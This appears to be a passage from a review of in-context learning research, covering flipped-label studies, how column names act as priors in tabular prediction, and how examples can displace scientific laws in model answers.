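Arbitrary labels were almost always easier than flipped ones. The gap was largest in medium-sized models and reached 74 points for text-curie-001 on SST-2. This is expected if both kinds of label require the same learning, but flipped labels also require the model to overcome a prior.

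### Uncertainty that more examples do not remove

Accuracy below 50% shows that the model followed the flipped labels more often than not, but not how confidently. Kossen and colleagues also tested flipped labels, and found that models learned them more slowly than arbitrary labels, and arbitrary labels more slowly than correct ones. They measured entropy, which is how evenly each model spread its probability over the possible labels. For two labels, entropy runs from 0 for complete certainty to 0.69 for an even split.

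On SST-2, with as many examples as would fit, the entropy of Llama-2-13B's predictions was 0.48 higher with flipped labels than with correct ones, a difference equal to most of the range from certainty to an even split. For Llama-2-70B the difference was 0.17. The uncertainty levelled off before the context window was full, so more examples were unlikely to remove it. Kossen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning could not fully overcome what these models had learned in pretraining.

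In these tests, small models did shift towards the flipped labels and large models did not shift completely, which contradicts the simple story about size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* likewise found that every model it tested could learn flipped labels, including some with fewer than 1.5 billion weights and some that do not use attention. But the smaller difference for Llama-2-70B on SST-2 fits the view of Wei and colleagues that large models are better at learning flipped labels.

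A good reasoner should not remain uncertain when it knows how reliable the labels are. In the earlier film example, five contradictions at 90% reliability were enough to make the reasoner almost certain that the labels were flipped. A long run of perfectly consistent labels should also persuade it that the labels are more than 90% reliable. A persistent gap therefore needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is that the models give old examples less weight, as they did with coin flips. If the evidence never adds up to more than about the last two examples, while the prior keeps its full strength, the model's belief will soon stop changing. In the film example, two contradictions made it 81% probable that the labels were flipped, so a reasoner with this limit would stay at 81% however long the prompt got.

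Kossen and colleagues found this kind of discounting when they changed the labels partway through a prompt. One version put correct labels first and flipped ones second, another reversed the order, and a third alternated them. If order carries no information, a model's predictions should have been the same in all three once it had seen equal numbers of both. Instead, they leaned towards whichever kind had come last. Liu reports a more extreme case, in which seven examples had the label "cat". Adding one correctly labelled "dog" example at the end of the prompt raised accuracy on dogs from 0% to 100%, while adding it at the beginning had no effect.

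Nobody has fitted discounting to the flipped-label results, so we can't conclude that it is the whole cause. Discounting earlier examples can also be reasonable when labels change partway through a prompt, because the recent ones are then the better guide.

Explaining the flip in words helped only when there were few examples. Kossen and colleagues put one of three statements before the examples: that negative means positive and positive means negative, that the model should ignore all prior knowledge, or that it should flip the meaning of every answer. On SST-2, where this worked best, the first and third statements initially improved the predictions of LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, but the advantage disappeared in long prompts. In some cases performance dipped in between, possibly because the model stopped following the statement. The early improvement still matters to someone with only five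 examples. Llama-2-70B, however, responded surprisingly little to any of the three statements.

### A score that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, makes the much stronger claim that a few examples cannot override the meaning of label words at all in small models. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight datasets, with one, two, four or eight examples per prompt. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of predictions.

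That rate is zero by definition. It counts the predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one:

override rate = P(prediction = true label and prediction = flipped label)

For a glowing review, the true label is "positive" and the flipped label is "negative", so no single prediction can match both. The same is true of the datasets with three labels, because the flip changes every label. Any model would score zero, whether it followed the flipped examples perfectly, ignored them or answered at random, so the figure provides no evidence about what small models can do.

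In the same study, eight flipped examples reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on SST-2 sentences from 90.4% with no examples to 47.4%. It agreed with the flipped label on the other 52.6%, and on 51.6% of the longer film reviews in IMDB. One flipped example had lowered accuracy on these sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40, and nothing suggests that accuracy would stop falling there.

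Krishna Kumar describes the mixed answers as incoherent. They might be, but an average of about 50% could also arise if the model consistently followed the flip with some sets of examples and rejected it with others. The belief-dynamics equation would predict the gradual change for a model with a strong prior, and prompts with many examples could carry it further.

The effect was different on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 40.6% with no examples, 78.4% with eight correctly labelled examples and 71.6% with eight whose labels were all flipped. Evidently, the flipped examples helped the model recognise the task but were too few to teach it the reversed labels. Lin and Lee's theory predicts this stage, in which biased labels still help with the familiar task.

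The table shows these results beside those of Wei and colleagues. The shares for their models are calculated on the assumption that every answer was one of the two labels.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Instruction | Answers that followed the flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, average of six tasks | 32 | none | up to 77.5% |
| PaLM, lowest accuracy | 32 | none | up to 69% |
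| Flan-PaLM | 32 | none | no more than about half |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SST-2 | 8 | classify the sentiment | 52.6% |

The comparison is loose, because the last row involves a single dataset, a quarter as many examples and a different kind of prompt. Krishna Kumar's prompts open by telling the model that it is a sentiment classifier and should label the review as positive or negative. This instruction supports the ordinary meaning of those words. If it raises the odds for that meaning from 19 to 1 to 999 to 1, four contradicting examples are still enough to overturn it when each is 90% reliable. At 60% reliability it takes 18, so a model that treats its examples as only that reliable would be right to keep the ordinary meaning after seeing eight.

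### Newer models and a test with images

Text-davinci-002 and PaLM are both from 2022, and the flipped-label results for the largest models are out of date. Today's leading systems may well follow flipped examples more readily, or detect the flipped labels and mention them in their output. More recent evidence comes from other kinds of model and variations on the test.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) repeated the sentiment test of Wei and colleagues on DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model wrote more when a high proportion of the examples had wrong labels. Its reasoning was longest when 75% of the labels were wrong and shorter when all of them were. This makes sense if length reflects difficulty, because the model can explain a fully flipped set with one simple rule, but a set with three-quarters of its labels flipped fits neither the usual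 meaning nor a complete reversal.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of four open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. They used eight datasets with flipped labels and put 24 to 100 examples in each prompt. The ability to follow flipped labels came and went during pretraining. The same model could follow the examples at one point, revert to the labels' usual meanings soon afterwards, and later follow the examples again, although its performance with correct labels stayed stable.

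Larger models followed the examples more often. On IMDB, for instance, the small models consistently kept to the labels' usual meaning. Success on one dataset did not reliably predict success on another. Across the checkpoints saved during training, the correlation between SST-2 and IMDB, both sets of film reviews, was only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic datasets was close to zero. The result of a single test of a finished model therefore depends partly on when its developers stopped training, which may account for some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

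Results also vary in practical use. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) compared original, flipped and arbitrary labels for detecting illicit promotion online. In one task, flipped and arbitrary labels performed badly with few examples but caught up with the original labels as more were added. In another, the original labels outperformed arbitrary ones at every number of examples.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether in-context examples can override a prior in models that take both images and text. When shown a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs are visible, such a model often answers two, because birds have two legs. The researchers built 510 counterfactual images of this kind and 650 images in which the usual answer was correct. The questions were about number, colour, shape, direction and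 position.

The examples in this study had correct labels. They showed other images, some ordinary and some altered, each with the answer that the image supported. Sixteen of them had the following effect on the two larger Qwen3-VL models:

| Model | Change on counterfactual images | Change on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |

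If the examples had taught only the answer format, the models should have improved on both kinds of image. The larger models' gains came almost entirely on images where the prior was wrong, so they must already have been able to see the third leg and were using the examples to decide how far to trust the prior.

The improvement came with a drop of 6 to 7 points in both models' counting accuracy on ordinary images. The smaller models, down to 2 billion weights, gained less, and their gains were less selective. Shuffling the labels barely affected these models. At 8 billion weights, examples lowered accuracy on counterfactual images for questions about direction.

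### When is it right to follow flipped labels?

In the picture test, the correct answer is unambiguous because the question asks what the image shows. With arbitrary labels, the answer is nearly as clear, because an author who labels praise "bar" throughout must want "bar" for the next positive review. Flipped labels are ambiguous. The author may have adopted a new convention, such as using "negative" to mean that the film passed a test for faults. Or someone may have swapped two spreadsheet columns by mistake, or may be trying to trick the model.

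More examples can establish that the labels are flipped, but not whether the flip is a coding error or a deliberate new convention, so they can't settle what the author wants done about it. Suppose that coding errors are three times as common as deliberate conventions. Both explanations predict flipped labels equally well, so the odds remain three to one after five examples or five hundred.

The best answer then depends on the model's task. A model predicting the next entry in the file should label a glowing review "negative", whatever caused the flip. But if the task is to give the author a usable label, the model should answer "positive", which has a 75% chance of being what the author wants. An instruction such as "classify the sentiment" raises that probability, because an author who had redefined the words would probably have mentioned it. If the prompt states that the labels are reversed,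 the model should answer "negative" for both tasks.

How a model should treat the examples depends partly on its training. PaLM was only pretrained, so it was right to follow the examples when a prompt contained nothing else. Instruction-tuned models such as Flan-PaLM have more reason to infer what the prompt's writer meant. The prompts of Wei and colleagues gave no instruction, so the case for keeping the labels' ordinary meaning was weaker there than in Krishna Kumar's prompts. There was still some case for it, because the labels were ordinary English words.

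Researchers tend to name their results without addressing whether a model should follow flipped labels. Wen and colleagues call following them "intelligence" and keeping the usual meaning the behaviour of a "parrot". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* treats following them as a matter of faithfulness to the examples. These tests measure whether a model can follow examples against its prior, which is a useful ability, but a model may still be wise not to use it. Liu points out that anyone who controls the examples in a prompt could use them to override a model's judgement, and a filter for hateful posts would be easy to reverse if it adopted whatever labels it saw.

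For most purposes, the worst outcome is a model that follows the flipped labels about half the time and their usual meaning the rest. If a model labels a thousand reviews the flipped way when the prompt's author wanted the usual way, swapping the two labels corrects them all. There is no simple correction if it follows the flip for 526 reviews and the usual meaning for 474. A model can reasonably be unsure which convention the author wants and still apply one of them throughout.

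A person given the flipped prompt would probably answer and add that the labels look reversed, or ask before starting. Most of these tests can't record either response, because they compare the probabilities of the label words or read only the first word of the reply. Krishna Kumar's scoring discards any answer that doesn't match a label, so it would have discarded a reply asking whether the columns had been swapped.

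## How much is background knowledge worth when data are scarce?

In a scientific table, much of a model's prior comes from the column names. A model that can identify what each column measures can narrow down the answer before it processes any rows. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Variable names provide priors* that this background knowledge makes a large difference with five examples but very little with a hundred.

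### Twenty tables from nine fields

Ma and colleagues tested five language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5) on 20 tables from fields such as structural engineering, chemistry and dental anatomy. Each table had 4 to 30 input columns. The models saw up to 100 rows as examples, then predicted one number for a new row, such as the hardness of a 3D-printed part, without writing out their reasoning. Conventional methods were given the same rows, and the best three of these were TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables, and two methods that combine many decision trees.

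The main measure, R², compares a method's squared errors with those from always predicting the average of the test values. A method scores 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if its squared errors are equally large in total, and below 0 if they are larger. The table gives median scores.

| Examples | Language models, with column names | Language models, without names | Best three conventional methods |
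|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | −13.4 | – |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

With five examples, the individual language models scored between 0.18 and 0.43, and the three conventional methods scored between −0.07 and 0.02. The conventional methods were easy to beat because, with only five rows, they can do little more than predict something near the average of those rows. Without the names, though, the language models did no better than the conventional methods. Including the names raised the language models' median score by 0.343 with five examples and by 0.04 with a hundred.

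The models might have memorized the tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) demonstrate this risk in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They removed every row of one class from the examples, so a learner that relied only on the examples could never have predicted that class. Claude Opus 4.6 still recovered the missing labels almost perfectly in the classic iris and breast cancer datasets.

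Six of the 20 tables were published after all five models had finished training, so the models could not have memorized their rows. Three of these tables contain bike and bus records from services that had published similar data for years, so the models could have known the general patterns. The other three contain new laboratory measurements. The language models outperformed the conventional methods by 0.34 to 0.61 on those three with five examples, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

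### What a name supplies

With names but no examples, the models predicted less accurately than a baseline that always guessed the average, and their predictions barely correlated with the true values. With five examples, they could use the same knowledge to make useful predictions.

In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) found a likely reason. They asked models to estimate the effect of each variable, with a margin of error, and then did the Bayesian arithmetic outside the model. In three problems built from known formulas, including the pressure drop along a pipe, a small Gemini model gave every relevant variable an effect in the right direction and every irrelevant one an effect of exactly zero, but it got the sizes of the effects wrong. This is similar to the coffee example, where the model can state the law of cooling but needs a few readings to find the constants.

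Ma and colleagues altered the names in several ways to find out what made them useful. The table shows the gain in R² over prompts without names, with five examples in each prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Gain in R² |
|---|---|
| Correct names for all columns | 0.343 |
| Correct names, but numbers multiplied by hidden factors | 0.234 |
| Names of the input columns shuffled | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

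The hidden factors made the typical size of each quantity useless, so the drop from 0.343 to 0.234 suggests that about a third of the benefit came from knowing typical sizes, such as roughly how strong concrete is. Most of the rest depended on matching each name to the right column. The small gain with shuffled names came mainly from the name of the quantity to be predicted, which stayed correct. The loss from using names from another field nearly vanished when Ma and colleagues compared the two prompts case by case, so those names did slight harm at most.

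Wrong names did surprisingly little damage, given that a model that relies on its prior should do worse when the prior describes the wrong column. The model may have detected the error from the values. If a column called "age" has values in the millions, the model has good reason to ignore the name. In Zou and Liu's procedure, the model states its prior before it sees any data, so it can't check the descriptions against the values. When they shuffled the descriptions of columns called only X1 to X8, errors were as much as 53% higher than with a vague prior.

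The gain also varies widely between tables. In a second prompt format, which gave the target's name and all units in both conditions, the median score rose by 0.305 when Ma and colleagues added the names of the input columns, but the gain on a typical table was only 0.089. Names helped greatly with tooth sizes and carbon emissions, but hardly at all with drug solubility in polymers, where the columns are technical descriptors of molecules. CARTE, a conventional method that also reads column names, gained only 0.008 from them with five examples, so the names are of little use without enough knowledge of what they mean.

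### How general is the advantage?

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) had earlier found the same pattern with older models in *Learning vs Retrieval*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B to predict used-car prices, insurance costs and chances of admission to graduate school from up to three columns of data. Real column names helped most with 10 examples, and the advantage had mostly disappeared by 100. Unrelated names did no better than labels such as "Feature 1". On the admissions data, names made almost no difference, perhaps because the models had seen little about Indian students, whom the data described.

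Zou and Liu found smaller and less reliable benefits. On recent New York house sales, a language model's prior reduced errors by 5.8% with 20 examples, but the benefit was gone by 100. On 18 other problems, also with 20 examples, the prior helped on six, made little difference on eight and raised errors by 9% to 57% on four. The results were weaker partly because Zou and Liu used a stronger baseline, a regression that keeps every estimated effect small unless the data show otherwise. They also started from 20 examples, when names already help less. Two of the four problems where errors rose used artificial data whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated.

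The models' own margins of error were a poor guide to when this would happen. Ranges meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. In a Bayesian calculation, how quickly the examples should override the prior depends on that margin.

Language models have no special advantage with numbers when the columns lack meaningful names. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the columns of 31 datasets with random mixtures of the originals, which no name could describe. As they increased the number of columns, eight conventional methods held steady or improved, while Claude Opus 4.6 got worse. By about 16 columns, it usually did no better than always guessing the most common class. The models in Ma and colleagues' study did better with unnamed columns, reaching 0.83 with a hundred examples, possibly because a few columns contain most of the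 information in many real tables.

With enough data, conventional methods can overtake language models even when the columns have names. *TabGemma* (2025) reports that a language model further trained on tables kept pace with conventional methods on numerical prediction up to about 1,000 examples, then fell behind.

### A beam whose examples leave one question open

In most real tables, the column names and the examples suggest the same relation, so a correct prediction doesn't show which of them the model used. Ma and colleagues therefore designed tasks in which the examples don't fully determine the relation. In one task, the models saw five beams, each as wide as it was deep. The deflection of a loaded beam is proportional to 1/(width × depth³), so making a beam deeper stiffens it far more than making it wider. But when width and depth are equal, the formula reduces to 1/width⁴ whichever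 dimension is cubed.

The model then has to predict the deflection of an upright beam, 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep, and of a flat one, 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep. According to the real formula, the upright beam bends a quarter as much as the flat one. If width and depth swapped roles in the formula, it would bend four times as much. The five examples fit both formulas equally well, so the model can only use the names "width" and "depth" to choose between them.

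Ma and colleagues summarised each pair of predictions in a relation score:

relation score = log(ratio of the two predictions) / log(ratio given by the real formula)

A model scores 1 if it predicts a ratio of a quarter, 0.5 if it predicts half as much bending for the upright beam, 0 if its predictions are equal, and −1 if it predicts a ratio of four.

The researchers tried 25 textbook formulas of this kind. For all 25, the median score was positive when the names were correct and negative when the researchers swapped them. With neutral descriptions, such as "first geometric dimension", the median score was 0 or very close to 0. Gemini 3 Flash's typical prediction was within 1% of the value the names implied, while DeepSeek-V3.2's was off by 56%.

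### When the examples contradict the names

In 12 of the tasks, Ma and colleagues then replaced some or all of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. In the beam task, these were beams of unequal width and depth whose deflections followed the exchanged formula. When all five examples contradicted the names, the median relation score fell from 0.89 to −0.24 with names and from 0 to −0.86 without them.

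They used the difference to calculate the prior weight:

prior weight = (score with names − score without names) / (1 − score without names)

The denominator is the difference between the model's score with the examples alone and the score the real formula would give. The numerator is how much the names raise the model's score. After five contradictions, the weight is (−0.24 + 0.86)/(1 + 0.86), or 0.33. After one, it is 0.56, because the score is 0.56 with names and still 0 without them. The average over one to five contradictions is 0.43.

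The models behind that average differ widely. The table also gives two quantities that Ma and colleagues estimated from longer prompts with 20 examples. The first is the probability each model seemed to assign at the start to the relation in the names, and the second is how much each contradiction multiplied the odds against that relation. The last column follows from these two estimates.

| Model | Prior weight | Starting probability of the names' relation | Odds multiplier per contradiction | Contradictions needed to reach even odds |
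|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.52 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.58 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 6 |

A high prior weight helped when the roles of the two inputs could not be inferred from the examples. With 20 such examples, Gemini 3 Flash was off by 17% and DeepSeek-V3.2 by 46%. A high weight hurt when the examples were informative and conflicted with the names, because the model was slow to follow the examples.

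Ma and colleagues suggest that models with a smaller prior weight may suit research in which new observations depart from established knowledge. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had a low weight because the names hardly affected it, and it also made poor use of the examples. Without names, four contradictions moved its score only to −0.30, compared with −0.81 or lower for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. A researcher who expects surprises needs a model that responds strongly to examples, and the prior weight doesn't measure the strength of that response.

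The weight varied even more between tasks. It was 0.17 for a formula that combines bending and twisting in a shaft, and 1.00 for the shear strength of soil, where the median prediction followed the names exactly even after five contradictions. How well known a formula is can't fully explain the variation, because one contradiction lowered the score for the von Mises stress formula, which is standard textbook material, from 1.00 to 0.22.

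### How Bayesian is the shift?

To test whether the models were updating by Bayes' rule, Ma and colleagues fitted an idealised Bayesian observer that considers only two hypotheses, the relation in the names and the exchanged one. After k contradicting examples, it gives the relation in the names a probability of

σ(a − kb)

Here a is the log prior odds, b is the log likelihood ratio of one contradiction, and σ converts log odds into a probability. The predicted relation score is twice that probability minus 1. Without names, a is 0.

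For Gemini 3 Flash, a starting probability of 0.92 gives a = 2.44, and a multiplier of 1.52 gives b = 0.42. After five contradictions, the log odds are 2.44 − 5 × 0.42, or about 0.35. The probability is then 0.59 and the predicted score is 0.17. The model's actual score in the five-example prompts was 0.13.

The best evidence for the Bayesian reading is that names seemed to change only a. If names set only the prior, a contradiction should carry the same weight with or without them. Ma and colleagues detected no difference in that weight for any model except DeepSeek-V3.2. They also suggest that the loss of recalled formulas reported by Jang and colleagues may be the same process, in which the prior's relative influence declines as examples accumulate.

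Their other tests are easier to pass than they look. The observer, fitted to prompts with up to five contradictions, predicted the prior weights at 8, 12, 16 and 20 contradictions with correlations of 0.87 to 0.997 for the same four models. But each correlation is based on only four points, and almost any falling curve will correlate with a weight that falls steadily. On individual tasks, the predicted scores were typically off by 0.26 to 0.58, on a scale from −1 to 1. A separate test of fit did not reject the observer for any model, even DeepSeek-V3.2, which moved towards the contradicting examples much faster than the observer predicted.

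A good fit doesn't show that a model updates by the right amount, because the researchers fitted both a and b to each model's behaviour. The contradicting examples contained no noise. In the beam task, the equal-sided beams reveal the constant in the formula, and one exact measurement of an unequal beam then shows which relation holds. A reasoner who knew that the data were exact and that only these two relations were possible would switch after one contradiction. The models instead behaved as if each contradiction were only 52% to 61% reliable.

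The prompt included no guarantee that the data were exact, so some distrust was reasonable. The column headings could plausibly have been wrong, but the new rows come from the same table, so a model should still have followed the examples in that case.

A strong prior can't explain the slow response either, because the models were also slow without names. With neutral descriptions and one decisive example among five, the median score stayed at 0, and with two it reached only −0.11. The models probably failed to work out what the example implied. They had reasoning switched off in these tasks, and it is hard to find an exponent without writing anything down. Ma and colleagues allowed reasoning in a separate run on the real tables, where it improved about as many results as it worsened, but they did not try it on the formulas. The formulas also had only two inputs, so it remains unclear how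 a model weighs its knowledge of more complicated relations.

In-between scores are also open to doubt because the observer assumes that an uncertain model blends the two relations. Under that assumption, a score of 0 means that width and depth matter equally. Blending can reduce an uncertain model's average error, but the blended relation matches neither the textbook nor the examples.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, ran a more direct test on an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They inferred its prior from predictions it made without examples, used Bayes' rule to update that prior on 25 examples, and compared the result with the model's actual predictions. Across four medical datasets and an artificial one, the two agreed only for the diabetes data. On three of the others, the comparison was unreliable because the model's predictions did not follow the linear form the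 test required. The prior inferred from its predictions was also less informative than the one it gave when asked directly, which suggests that it had relevant knowledge and did not apply it.

Newer models can also depart from Bayes' rule when the evidence is a statement rather than a set of examples. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the fraction of a model's initial preference between two answers that remains after the prompt presents evidence for one of them. An exact Bayesian would keep the whole preference, measured in log odds, for a weight of 1. Across nine models, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. The weight also depended on the apparent source of the evidence. Gemma-4-E4B kept 0.60 of its initial preference when the evidence came from a user and none when the same kind of evidence came from a software tool.

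## Do models keep and drop their knowledge at the right times?

A good reasoner keeps its knowledge when the examples agree with it and revises it when they don't. Two studies from 2026 found models doing the reverse. In one, GPT-5.2 used scientific laws less often after seeing examples that followed those laws. In the other, two small models kept generating table rows with the wrong mix of categories even after seeing a hundred real rows.

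### Dropping a law that the examples support

The consumer surplus problem described earlier is one of 60 tasks that Jang and colleagues built from textbook formulas in biology, chemistry, economics, physics and geoscience. In each task, the model has to work out hidden quantities from a few measurements and then put them into a formula.

One of the tasks uses Newton's law of cooling. Suppose a cup of coffee is at 84°C, then 52°C ten minutes later and 36°C ten minutes after that, and the question is when it will reach 30°C. Under the law, the temperature gap between the coffee and the room shrinks by the same factor every ten minutes. The readings fit only a room temperature of 20°C, which makes the gaps 64, 32 and 16 degrees. The gap halves every ten minutes, so it will be down to 10 degrees, and the coffee to 30°C, about 26.8 minutes after the first reading.

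Suppose the prompt also gives the answers for two other cups. One had readings of 84, 54 and 39 and took 33.2 minutes, and the other had readings of 84, 50 and 33 and took 22.8 minutes. The new readings are halfway between these, so a model could average the two times and answer 28.0. That answer is off by more than a minute because the time does not vary linearly with the readings. The real problems are harder, since finding the room temperature takes trial and error. GPT-5.2 solved 26% of them with no examples and 18% with ten.

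Jang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 50 problems per task in each condition. They used the same law to calculate the examples' outputs and the correct answer, and left the working out of the examples. GPT-4o then classified each solution as derived from the law, fitted to the examples, or a mixture. Its labels matched those of human judges on 96 of 100 solutions.

| Field | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, ten examples | Derived from the law, no examples | Derived from the law, ten examples |
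|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 65.7% |

Use of the law fell by 6 to 20 points in every field, a shift that Jang and colleagues call knowledge displacement. Overall accuracy fell only from 73.2% to 71.8%, so it hardly reflects the shift. In economics, a single example lowered accuracy to 76.4%, and twenty examples lowered it no further than ten did.

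Three other models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3) showed the same pattern, losing 6 to 10 points of accuracy in economics and gaining 10 to 18 in geoscience. Jang and colleagues also measured answer probabilities directly in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Ten examples typically made the law's answer 59% to 82% less probable and the answer from a straight-line fit 4 to 17 times more probable.

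### Is this Bayesian updating?

Ma and colleagues suggest that it is, because the prior contributes less as examples accumulate. The prior's weight should fall, but the prediction need not change. A reasoner with a Beta(8,2) prior who sees four successes and one failure still puts the chance of success at 0.80, because the success rate in the examples equals the prior mean.

An example that agrees with a law should also make a reasoner surer of that law. Suppose the reasoner is 90% sure that the surplus formula applies, and thinks that otherwise the output is equally likely to be any of 1,000 values. If the first example's output exactly matches the formula's, the odds that the formula applies rise from 9:1 to 9,000:1. GPT-5.2 instead became 12 points less accurate in economics after one example.

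The examples in Ma and colleagues' formula tasks either contradicted the names or left the question open, so these tasks provide no evidence that examples should weaken a law they agree with.

A Bayesian account could still work if the examples change the model's belief about something other than the law. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, a prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. Ten lines that each end in a bare number suggest that the next will too, with no derivation. The model's belief in the law could then stay the same while it becomes less likely to use the law.

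### What improved in geoscience

Jang and colleagues discount the gain in geoscience because, they say, the model stopped deriving answers and interpolated instead. Their main example suggests that the model used the examples to derive the correct relationship. A grain sinks through water at a constant speed, and the model has to predict its new fall time after the depth shifts by a stated amount. Without examples, GPT-5.2 subtracted the shift and answered 66.6, when the correct time was 197.7. With ten examples, it worked out that the time scales with (depth + shift)/depth and got the right answer.

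At a constant speed, fall time is proportional to depth, so the equation in this second solution is the law with the right sign for the shift, although Jang and colleagues describe the solution as pattern-fitting with "no physics". The examples supplied a convention that the model could not get from physics. Accuracy on this task rose from 26% to 100%, which accounts for nearly half of the gain in geoscience.

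The totals show the same pattern. Out of 600 geoscience problems, GPT-5.2 solved about 80 more with examples than without. Mixed solutions, in which the model used a formula but took its constants from the examples, account for about 65 of that increase. A good reasoner would do the same with the coffee readings. A second classification looks less favourable, because solutions that got the right numbers from a wrong law rose from 10% to 21% of the total, but Jang and colleagues include solutions like the one for the sinking grain in that group.

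### Do bare answers invite interpolation?

The two prompts differed in more than the examples. Both told the model to show its reasoning, but the one without examples ended with "Solve step by step", while the one with ten ended with "Answer=", the same marker that came before each bare number in the examples. The "Answer=" ending may have made GPT-5.2 less careful even when it used the law. In economics, solutions derived from the law were right 88.3% of the time without examples and 78.2% with them. This drop accounts for about half of the overall fall in accuracy, though we can't be more exact because the mix of problems solved from the law also changed.

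Other studies suggest that such cues matter. *DeepSEA* (2026), a test in Southeast Asian languages, reports that three examples that gave only answers lowered scores in mathematics and science, but raised most models' scores in question answering and summarisation. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), starting a response with "Answer" leads to short answers and moves the model's internal state closer to the one produced by short question-and-answer texts. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that the measured effect of five examples in arithmetic reversed when they stopped models from writing out their reasoning before giving a direct answer.

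The cue probably doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 ten worked solutions to other economics tasks, its accuracy was 77.5%, 11 points lower than with no examples. These solutions contained plenty of reasoning and no results from the same task to interpolate between. But they also introduced other formulas, which may have caused separate errors. Worked solutions to the same task raised accuracy to 99.7%, but the model could copy the procedure from them. The most direct control would be to put "Solve step by step" after the ten bare examples, but the experiment didn't include it.

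### Other examples that lower accuracy

Good worked solutions can also harm models that already reason at length. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five such models high-quality solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. On a 2025 mathematics competition, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models tended to treat similar problems as identical. In one case, the example ruled out adjacent pairs, and the model applied the same rule to a new problem that ruled out only three chosen chairs in a row. *TEMPER* (2026) reports a smaller loss on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, where worked examples reduced twelve open models' average score from 80.9% to 74.9%.

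In classification, examples may lower a model's score because of which ones were chosen. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 out of 1 with no examples, 0.64 with two and 0.79 with five. Two examples can show at most two of the four topics, so the model may have favoured the topics it was shown. Gemini Flash Lite, however, scored slightly higher with two examples than with none.

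*Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports that examples lowered accuracy in 12 of 21 combinations of model and task. The largest drop, 26 points, was in predicting case outcomes. The researchers suspect that examples of rare outcomes distorted the model's estimate of how common each outcome was. If so, the model made a reasonable inference from an unrepresentative sample.

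Such losses are far from universal. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved text classification by 1% to 3% for GPT-5.2, and often by more than 10% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

### Keeping frequencies that the examples contradict

Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026) studied the opposite failure in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*. They had two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, generate realistic rows for three tables: credit card transactions, census records and a bank's marketing records. The prompt described the columns and included between 0 and 100 real rows as examples. Each model generated 10,000 rows per condition, one at a time.

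The researchers measured error as the share of generated rows that would have to change to match the real frequencies. If real customers are 50% married, 30% single and 20% divorced, and the generated ones are 80%, 10% and 10%, the error is 0.30. For numerical columns, they first grouped the values into 50 equal-width ranges. The table gives average errors for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Table and type of column | No examples | 10 examples | 100 examples |
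|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, numbers | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Credit cards, categories | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Census, numbers | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Census, categories | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Bank, numbers | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Bank, categories | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

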